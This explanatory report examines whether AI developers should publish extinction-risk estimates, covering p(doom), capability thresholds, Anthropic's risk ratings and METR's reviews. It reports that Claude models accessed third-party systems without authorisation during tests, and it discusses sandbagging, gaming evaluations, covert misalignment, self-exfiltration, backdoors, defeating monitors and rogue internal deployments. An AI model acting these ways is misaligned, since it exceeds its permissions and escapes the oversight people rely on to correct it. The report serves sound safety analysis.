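# Should frontier AI developers publish extinction-risk estimates for new models?

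## What an extinction-risk estimate for a new model would measure

An extinction-risk estimate for an AI model is a stated probability that the model, used in a specified way over a specified period, contributes decisively to the death of every human. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually rate a new model's danger in words such as "low". Some of their researchers, and some of the scientists whose work they build on, put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% or more.

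Extinction-risk estimates cover two kinds of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* separates cases in which people use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance by having it design a pathogen, from cases in which people lose control of the AI itself. Most worry about losing control is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans at every intellectual task. Many researchers expect superintelligence to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to make it act on human intentions.

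Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote in a thread on X that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out, and two days later Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger as putting that chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. He also cited the company's latest risk report and wrote, "I think the risk from present models is low." Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out that the 10% was his own view, and Anthropic has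 not adopted it as an official figure.

Coxon made the same distinction between present and future systems. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models could at worst hack into something and damage infrastructure.

A person can consistently believe both the 10% and the "low" estimates because they are answers to different questions, though together they looked to many readers like a contradiction, or like a company excusing its own products.

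### Four probabilities that share a name

People most often quote p(doom), a person's probability that AI as a whole, including systems nobody has built yet, will lead to existential catastrophe. Hubinger's 10% is a narrower p(doom), the probability that everyone dies because of AI within ten years.

A developer could also estimate the risk from its whole programme, which is the chance that some system it builds, now or later, plays the decisive part in causing extinction. The risk from a single model is narrower, and is what this report means by an extinction-risk estimate. The last measure, the model's marginal risk, is how much releasing the model, rather than withholding it, raises the probability of extinction: P(extinction | release) − P(extinction | withhold).

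Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer holds the following views. All the numbers are invented.

| Quantity | What has to happen | Her probability |
|---|---|---|
| p(doom), counting only extinction within ten years | AI from any source kills everyone | 12% |
| Risk from her employer's programme | A system her employer builds in those ten years is decisive | 3% |
| Risk from the new model | This model is decisive | 1 in 100,000 |
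| Marginal risk of release | Everyone dies if the company releases the model, and would have lived otherwise | 1 in 500,000 |

She thinks four companies are about equally likely to build the fatal system, so she assigns her employer a quarter of the 12%. She thinks the new model cannot outwit the people who oversee it, so her estimate for that model allows only for a small chance that the tests missed something. A rival already sells a model of about the same ability, so she thinks the rival's model would have done the same damage in four out of five scenarios in which the new model is decisive. Her reasoning is ordinary and consistent, even though her largest number is 60,000 times her smallest.

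She and Hubinger both think nearly all the danger comes from systems that do not exist yet, so she rejects the assumption that p(doom) is shared equally among all the models that companies will release. If 40 frontier models appeared over the decade and each carried the same risk r, a p(doom) of 0.12 would mean that 1 − (1 − r)^40 = 0.12, and r would be about 0.3%. That is some 300 times her estimate for the new model.

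Marginal risk can be negative if a model helps defenders more than attackers, for example by finding and patching security holes. It can also exceed the model's own risk if a release frightens rivals into taking less care over safety. The same comparison can be made for a whole company, and people at Anthropic seem to rely on it. Coxon said his former colleagues understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, and so feel they must build advanced AI first. Someone who believes that can accept a programme risk of 3% and still think the world is safer with the company than without it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer objected that Anthropic had never made this case in numbers. They knew of no published analysis comparing the risk the company creates with the risk it removes. The three write for the Machine Intelligence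 Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, though they speak only for themselves.

### What a developer has to fix before the number means anything

Whichever of the four quantities is estimated, the event also has to be defined, because people who give a p(doom) often have different events in mind. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios noted in its explanation of the term, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Three of the views reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* differ in this way. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, gave 10–20% for human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which might or might not leave survivors. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment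 at OpenAI and had just joined its board, described two events other than extinction: he expected that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and wrote that in that case "most people could die".

"Doom" usually means existential catastrophe, which is also broader than extinction. In the forum thread *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming*, a contributor gives the example of a civilisation that falls back to a pre-industrial state and never recovers. This counts as an existential catastrophe even though people survive, and the contributor argued that the existential risk from warming can be far higher than the extinction risk. Laws and company policies instead use the term "catastrophic risk", with thresholds that vary but are all below extinction.

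Extinction would involve more than a billion deaths, so the chance of a billion deaths is at least as high as the chance of extinction. But loss of control and extinction can each happen without the other. Humans might lose control of AI and survive, or a terrorist might kill everyone with a pathogen designed with the help of an AI that did exactly what its user asked. Suppose someone puts the chance of loss of control at 20%, thinks a quarter of those cases would end in extinction, and adds 1% for extinction through misuse. Their headline could truthfully give either a 20% chance of loss of control or about a 6% chance of extinction.

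Even when people agree on exactly which event they are estimating, they can give the same probability for quite different reasons. Someone who puts the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone by 2032 at one in a million may think that AI able to do it will not exist by then, that it will exist but behave well, or that it will seize power but leave people alive. A sudden jump in capability should alarm someone who relied on the first belief much more than someone who relied on either of the others.

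The period an estimate covers matters because a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year if it is spread evenly, but could be nearly zero this year if it is not. Coxon's thread spoke of the end of the decade. In later interviews, International Business Times reports, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, which is an earlier deadline and a different event. An estimate for a single model needs to specify both how long the model is in use and how long afterwards a harm still counts. A company can withdraw a model from its own service after a year, but stolen copies could remain in use.

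What an estimate measures also depends on which uses of the model it covers. Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. Internal deployment is the developer's use of the model for its own work, and it often begins before release. An estimate that starts on release day leaves out whatever might go wrong during that earlier use. It also leaves out training. Collman and colleagues thought the lack of standards for training was a glaring gap in Anthropic's policy of March 2025, which had standards for deployment and security, because training can itself be dangerous. The risk also depends on the form of release. In the 2023 online dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one participant was fairly confident that testers could tell whether "a given deployment of a given model" threatens human existence, but less confident about models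 whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model or attach new tools to it, so a model that was harmless when tested may not stay harmless.

Safeguards can change the estimate by several powers of ten. If a model without safeguards carried a 1 in 1,000 extinction risk from misuse, refusals and monitoring that stopped 99% of dangerous attempts would reduce the risk to 1 in 100,000, while stopping 90% would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. This calculation treats every attempt as equally dangerous, which understates the remaining risk because the most skilled attackers are the most likely to get through. Collman and colleagues thought developers trusted safeguards far too much, and wrote that protections against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) tend to fail within days or minutes of release.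 Readers who agree will want to see the estimate without safeguards alongside the estimate with them.

The estimate depends most on whether it counts a model's help in building a more dangerous successor, which is also the choice people most easily overlook. Hubinger fears superintelligence that comes out of recursive self-improvement, which has to start from a model some company already has. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that securing and monitoring AI systems would matter much more once they could fully build their own successors (quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*).

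If the researcher with the four numbers counts only what the new model does itself, her estimate of its risk stays at 1 in 100,000. But she could also count its help with research. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the model's work was an essential step, given that her employer builds the fatal system, the model's risk becomes a third of 3%, or 1%. Her estimate is then a thousand times higher, though her beliefs about the world haven't changed.

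Her marginal risk of release hardly changes, because a model that the company withholds from the public can still help its engineers in-house. The company would have to stop internal deployment to remove that part of the risk, and even then the engineers might just go back to last year's model and lose only a few weeks. So a developer could honestly publish a tiny marginal risk of release for a model that it uses every day to build the system its own staff fear. It is unclear from Hubinger's post whether his "low" includes this kind of help.

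### Why a capability threshold gives no probability

Developers have mostly avoided these questions in their safety policies by using capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger a requirement for stronger safeguards. The approach took shape in 2023, when ARC Evals, a model-testing organisation now called METR, promoted responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a developer specifies how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. Anthropic's March 2025 policy, for example, called for stricter protections once a model passed key thresholds for weapons of mass destruction or autonomous AI research.

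A risk threshold is a level of probability and severity of harm above which an activity is unacceptable. An example would be a rule that no model may carry more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction while it is in use. Applying that rule requires an estimate of the probability, whereas applying a capability threshold requires a test.

The probability that a model causes extinction depends on more than its score on a capability test. If a test shows that a model can guide a trained biologist through every step of making a dangerous pathogen, the risk of extinction still depends on how many people who want to do so can access the model, whether the safeguards stop them, whether the pathogen works outside the laboratory, and whether it could reach even the most isolated people. Two companies could have identical models with the same test scores, but the risks would differ if one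 gave access to fifty vetted employees and the other put the weights on the internet. Passing the test's threshold also triggers stronger protections, so a model just above the threshold may well be safer than one just below it.

A model that stays below the line may still pose some risk. Collman and colleagues stress that a test shows only the least a model can do, because later users may get more out of it than the testers did and a capable model may deliberately underperform.

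The participant in the 2023 dialogue who trusted deployment tests tried to link them to a number. They proposed scaling models up in small steps, each about a quarter of the jump between two GPT generations, and designing a test that gives warning while the chance of doom is still under 1%. They thought the same assurance at 0.1% might be harder to get. The other participant accepted this for a system picked at random but not for the systems companies will actually submit, arguing that a company with billions of dollars at stake will work on its model until it passes, and by then the test will no longer measure what it used to. Neither cited an experiment. The objection seems right about the incentive, though how much that incentive undermines a test depends on how much the developer knows about the test beforehand. Even the optimistic claim yields only "under 1%", which would not distinguish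 the researcher's 1 in 100,000 from a risk several hundred times larger.

Collman and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none provided for assigning probabilities.

### Who has asked for a number, and for which one

Calls for AI developers to be frank about extinction risk go back at least to 2023. In an online discussion of AI safety that year, one writer wanted each company to state openly that it was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans), that doing so could cause human extinction, why its situation nevertheless justified the attempt, and what observations would make it consider stopping. The statement did not have to include figures. Another participant suggested something simpler, a page on the company's website describing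 its views on risk, and drafted an example with made-up numbers. In the example, the company's leadership estimates a risk of around 10% that AI kills over a billion people, and around 3% that the company's own AI does so within five years. The leadership also gives separate estimates for an AI that takes over a large part of the world mostly by itself (10%) and an AI that assists terrorists (3%). The participant would have accepted even a very optimistic page, because outsiders could then point to a clear disagreement.

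The sample page distinguishes p(doom) from the risk of one company's programme, which most public statements do not. It has no line for the risk from a single model, and the event it defines is a billion deaths rather than extinction.

Collman and colleagues go further, asking developers who think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to "quantify those beliefs where others can see and critique them". They want an estimate of the total risk to society from a given approach, with an allowance for dangers nobody has thought of, and they want a developer to halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. Their questions divide the total into the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, of failing to detect it, and of having no adequate protection against it, plus the risk that remains once every available protection is in place. The request is partly a challenge,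 since they believe disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence and predict that the companies' beliefs would look poorly justified once written down. This helps explain why a company might hesitate to accept the request, though it doesn't make the request unreasonable.

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, made the best-known demand for such an estimate. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he called on companies to calculate a "Compton constant", which he and three students had defined in a paper as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The name honours Arthur Compton, the physicist who estimated the odds of a runaway reaction before the Trinity nuclear test of 1945. "It's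 not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," Tegmark said. He hoped that a figure agreed by several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

His own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian. That figure is conditional on somebody building such an AI. It doesn't include the probability that anybody will, or by when, and it doesn't apply to any model now on sale. It can also be consistent with Hubinger's much lower figure. For example, if the 90% is the chance of losing control, superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and half the cases of lost control end with everyone dead, then the chance of extinction from superintelligence that arrives in that period is 13.5%.

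Tegmark demands that a company calculate the risk from a particular system before releasing it, but that system is still hypothetical. For a model that a developer plans to release next month, the closest match in these proposals is the question from Collman and colleagues about how much risk remains after all the safeguards are in place, which they apply to a company's whole approach rather than to a single model.

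## What developers now publish about catastrophic risk

Anthropic has published overall ratings of the catastrophic risk from its models since October 2025. All of these ratings, up to the one for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, are words or phrases rather than probabilities, and none rates extinction risk specifically. Other developers' current practice is less clear because the newest safety framework that Collman and colleagues reviewed dates from March 2025. Another company could have published a numerical risk estimate for a named model since then.

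Anthropic publishes its ratings in system cards and risk reports. A system card comes out with a model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. In its periodic risk reports, the company argues for its assessment of the catastrophic risk from the models it has in use, including those it never releases.

### From "very low" to "low"

The first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the models that Anthropic was selling in the summer of 2025, as practice for duties that the company's safety policy might later impose. It rated the risk of sabotage "very low, but not fully negligible", defining sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

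That definition covers a model that secretly poisons its successor's training data, but not one that helps its makers build a dangerous successor as they asked. Anthropic deals with that danger separately, under automated research and development (R&D). A "low" rating for sabotage or misalignment therefore leaves out the kind of help that raised the invented researcher's estimate a thousandfold in the example above.

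In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 put the risk at "very low but not negligible", almost the same rating Anthropic had given an earlier model. That month's edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) also rated the danger from automated R&D as very low. Anthropic later rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, its next large step up in ability, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered tolerable for a model of that ability but not for much more capable ones.

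The executive summary of Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, originally described the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June, the company changed this to "very low" to match the body of the document. Anthropic does not tie either term to a quantity, so someone who had read only the summary could not have noticed the error.

Less than two months later, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The new rating appeared in its risk report of 14 August 2026, which describes the state of affairs on 15 July. Anthropic gave recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

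Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating of one risk from "very low" to "low", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The Anthropic document that made this change also disclosed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A rating can reflect only what the company knows about its own operations at the time, and in February Anthropic did not know enough.

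The rating for misalignment risk has remained "low" since then. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 kept that rating in November, and thezvi tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### The argument behind the August rating

The rating concerns a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. It might alter the results of safety research, for instance. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers eight ways this could happen, including planting backdoors in code for future models to use, copying itself to outside computers, and skewing decisions inside a major government. It focuses on Mythos 5 and on Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release.

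Anthropic measures this risk as expected harm. For each kind of misalignment the expected harm is

chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

The company distinguishes misalignment it has reason to think exists from misalignment it does not know about. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour over a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

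| Kind of misalignment | How likely or how harmful | Whether safeguards would stop a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Three more claims complete the argument. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately introduced misalignment is low.

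Claim 1 matters most because much of the evidence for the other claims is that Anthropic looked for serious misalignment and did not find it. That is reassuring only if the models cannot hide misalignment. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that several of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The entries in the table are therefore not independent, and a single mistake about the models' covert ability would raise several of them together.

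In Claim 3, for example, Anthropic offers four lines of evidence against unknown pervasive misalignment. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on tests of the current models' behaviour, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately misaligned models and on the current models' training process. It combines these into an overall judgement of "very unlikely". This reasoning is sound if the four lines of evidence could fail independently. But the experience with earlier models and the behavioural tests both count as evidence only if Anthropic's staff would have noticed a serious problem, so a model good at hiding its misalignment would make both unreliable.

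Anthropic's argument that its safeguards would work against reversible harm depends on four linked claims. A model would have to try more than once, many of its attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and the company would then act in time. Anthropic argues separately about irreversible harm, such as a model escaping to outside computers, but thezvi was not persuaded that the company could reliably prevent future models from escaping.

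His objection to Claim 6 seems right. Misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown has already got past the company's checks, so it is odd to rely on the same company to contain it. But the objection has limited effect, because the table multiplies that entry by a probability that Anthropic calls very low. His objection to Claim 7 is more serious. A company that has an answer to each of the eight dangers it thought of has not learned much about those it missed, which add to the total regardless of the table's other entries.

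Anthropic lists several of these doubts among its own limitations, including that covert abilities may be stronger than it believes and might appear suddenly as models grow. It also had Claude review the risk assessment and published the review. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that models may have learned to do well on the tests Anthropic uses to assess them.

#### Why Anthropic changed the word

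Anthropic says its claims still add up to a very low risk. It chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain, but maintained that its arguments "likely still support" the old designation. thezvi objected that Claim 8 already puts the risk from deliberate misalignment at "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one source. He thought "low" was the lowest rating Anthropic could have given, and he leaned towards "medium".

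Two weeks before the report came out, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during tests of their hacking ability. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and in August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

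Anthropic did not notice the January incident for about seven months. These cases therefore weaken any argument that no incident occurred because the developer saw none. They do not show that the models can act covertly, because the transcripts recorded what Claude did and Anthropic found the incidents once it searched thoroughly.

Evidence on the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI agents is similarly mixed. METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company trying to defeat the monitoring and succeeded with modest effort. METR nevertheless judged that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

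#### Whether "low" stands for a number

Anthropic's report follows the structure of a quantitative estimate but uses words instead of numbers. After reading the report, thezvi concluded that "very low", "low" and "medium" had no strict definitions, so the final rating was bound to be somewhat impressionistic.

The ambiguity grows when the words are multiplied together. Suppose misalignment certainly exists, "low" harm means 1% of a full catastrophe, and safeguards that are "likely" to work let 1% of that harm through. The expected harm is then one ten-thousandth of a catastrophe. If both figures are 10% instead, it is one hundredth, which is 100 times as much, and both are fair readings of the words. It is also impossible to say how much the risk rose in August, because Anthropic published neither the old quantity nor the new one.

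Even a figure for the August rating would measure expected harm, not the probability of extinction. Expected harm of one ten-thousandth of a catastrophe could mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of the whole catastrophe, or a much larger chance of a much smaller harm. To estimate the probability of extinction, Anthropic would have to separate the outcomes in which everyone dies from the rest.

Anthropic does publish numbers on its models' capabilities. To judge whether AI could replace its research staff, it measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems the company has already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace the staff. For Mythos 5.2, it estimated that experts working on one biological task would have needed 15 working days to match the results without the model, compared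 with 8.4 days for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that this did not cross its higher threshold for biological weapons, and thezvi agreed, but he wanted to know what number would have crossed it.

Anthropic has given one direct explanation of why it does not publish a probability. In the August report's section on automated R&D, it described outcomes as bad as humanity losing control over civilisation entirely, but wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", in a passage that thezvi quotes. Disagreement among the staff makes it hard to publish one number, but the company could still publish the range of their estimates.

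### What METR could see, and where it disagreed

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, or sections of them, five times between October 2025 and November 2026. The terms differed from one review to the next, and they affect how much weight a reader should give METR's agreement.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling on how autonomous Opus 4 was. Key employees answered METR's questions in writing and in interviews. Anthropic also asked METR to say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. METR found them small and justified on balance, since they mostly hid training details that competitors could have used. Anthropic (2025) had also let its technical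 employees read the redacted passages, which provided another check on the redactions.

A year later METR had much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither and requested no changes that altered a conclusion. The reviewers expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

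METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, is based on a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

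METR accepted Anthropic's bottom line every time, but its reservations are more informative than its verdicts. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR responded to the August report as a whole by questioning the methodology while affirming that risk is low.

In October 2025, METR's main worry was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing any of it down where a monitor could read it. METR thought this unlikely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, but lowered its confidence slightly. It listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and seventeen in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR's summary calls the sabotage risk "low", while its detailed conclusions call the risk from internal use "very low". This difference in wording seems to have drawn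 no objections in 2025, but Anthropic's move from one of these terms to the other made headlines ten months later.

METR also agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6, but added in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks.

The sharpest criticism in METR (2026) concerned the February report's section on automated R&D. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted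 one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of the work.

For this judgement, METR (2026) drew on answers to more than two dozen questions from its earlier review and on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the sabotage report. It concluded that, if it relied only on the evidence in the original risk report, it "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low.

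METR still accepted the rating because of what it had learned after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it doing so. This evidence was a good reason to believe in May that the model was safe, but it was not available in February, when Anthropic had to decide whether to release it. The review of the sabotage report has the same weakness, since METR's confidence came partly from weeks of public use. A probability meant to inform a release decision would have to be estimated without such evidence.

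By November, METR and Anthropic disagreed about the possibility that the February report had overlooked. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D is reached when AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. In August, Anthropic thought it had not reached that point. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

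A few days later Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold either. This time thezvi objected strongly, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, though he considered the two reasonably close in ability. The central estimate is so close to the threshold of 2 that it is hard to be confident which side the company is on. METR's position is still coherent, because crossing an early-warning threshold means that a danger may be approaching, and the models that cross it can still carry a low risk themselves.

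### Assessing companies instead of models

All these reviews began with a document that Anthropic had written. In May 2026 METR published an assessment it had designed itself, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which took the company as its unit of study. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing.

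METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without any human knowing of it or permitting it. It divided the evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards). METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' attempts to find it and shut it down. It expected the robustness of possible rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

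This approach suits a danger that starts before release, because METR can repeat a study of the whole company on a fixed schedule. Anthropic also now reviews a model before widespread internal use, but thezvi noted that this early review is much shorter than the later one and has to rely mostly on tests of unfinished versions. METR again gave its result in words rather than as a probability, and "plausibly" could mean 10% or 60%. The result also concerns a small rogue deployment, which is far less severe than extinction.

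The companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements, but METR acknowledged that they had influence in other ways. Any company could have withdrawn partway through without METR telling the public. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this only where it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. To keep good working relationships, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor important to the assessment. One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its findings but said that the pilot was not built to provide robust accountability.

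xAI is not among the four companies. Since METR allowed silent exits, its absence does not show whether it declined, dropped out or never received an invitation.

### Other developers, and a warning to investors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind report whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, Axios reported. A finding about a capability threshold doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe, whereas Anthropic's ratings are meant to show how large the risk is. But an outsider with access to a model can test a claim about its capabilities, while nobody can test a rating of "low" until Anthropic explains what would count as more than low.

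Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks. None of the five frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed assigned any probabilities, so none could be used to apply a risk threshold stated as a probability. Companies revise these documents often, though. Anthropic, for example, changed its thresholds for automated R&D and for biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports.

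Anthropic's plainest language about extinction is in its draft share prospectus of September 2026, which warns investors of "existential risks to humanity". The company has since filed its registration document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to thezvi. The warning appears in about 80 pages of risk factors, where a company can list a danger without estimating how likely it is. Risk factors also cover the years in which someone might hold the shares, so they include systems that Anthropic has yet to build. The warning is therefore closer to a statement about the risk from the company's whole programme than about the risk from Mythos 5.2 or any other model it has released.

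## How a probability could be calculated for one model

Anthropic's August argument would be a rough risk model if it used numbers instead of words. A risk model describes the steps from an AI model's behaviour to a harm and gives a probability for each step. Engineers have built similar models for decades, including for nuclear reactors. No published example seems to cover the steps from a named AI model to extinction.

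SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has adapted the techniques to AI. Its paper *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as building scenarios that trace how a hazard leads to a harm, together with estimating how likely and how severe each scenario would be. Estimates made without scenarios can miss whole routes to disaster. People also need the estimates to weigh a risk against a benefit.

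To calculate a probability, a developer would therefore choose scenarios, break each into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each event given the earlier ones, combine these estimates, and work out how much errors in them could change the result. There is no agreed method for any of these steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that developers' emerging safety practices often fit badly with established risk management.

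### Choosing the scenarios

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's general method. Analysts sort possible attacks by attacker, target and route, then model the most relevant combinations. These categories suit misuse, but for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, analysts could instead use Anthropic's eight pathways to sabotage, although each ends well short of human extinction.

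A fault tree helps to find scenarios that do end in extinction. The analyst writes the disaster at the top and works backwards, asking at each level what could have caused the event above. Some causes have to occur together (an AND gate), such as the release of a lethal pathogen and a failure to contain it. Others are alternatives (an OR gate), such as a terrorist using the model to design the pathogen and the model designing it unprompted. For independent alternatives A and B,

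P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

When both probabilities are around one in a million, the last term is negligible, so the analyst can add the scenarios' probabilities. Leaving a scenario out of the tree amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) see these missing scenarios as the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from AI. They sort events into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those known only to God, and they want to keep moving events out of the last group. In their method, one team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group with experience pricing risks for insurance estimates how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how much damage it would do, while also keeping up with real incidents. The first team combines the answers into a revised estimate of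 the risk, publishes it with the story, and starts on another story.

Their analysis favours keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. Someone who has just spent weeks making a catastrophe sound plausible is unlikely to judge its plausibility well.

Their precedent is a US government exercise on terrorism insurance. The government gave insurers the street corner, time, wind conditions and quantity of caesium-137 for a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta, and asked for their likely losses. The insurers did not have to estimate the probability of the attack, which is harder than estimating the losses and is what an extinction estimate requires.

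Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which catastrophes occur at random at an average rate λ and each causes a loss Z. The expected loss over a time t is then λt times the average Z. Extinction can happen only once, so the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one event, which is 1 − e^(−λt). For rare events this is close to λt, so a rate of one in a million a year would give a probability of about one in 100,000 over ten years.

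A more detailed scenario is easier for an underwriter to price but less likely to happen. The chance of a bomb at that corner on that particular morning was almost zero. Anyone who adds up the probabilities of such scenarios has to decide which group of events each one represents, and underwriting experience doesn't settle that.

### An invented chain for one model

An event tree follows a scenario forwards. It starts from an initiating event and branches at each later step according to whether the step happens. The branch on which everything goes wrong is a chain, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it:

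P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

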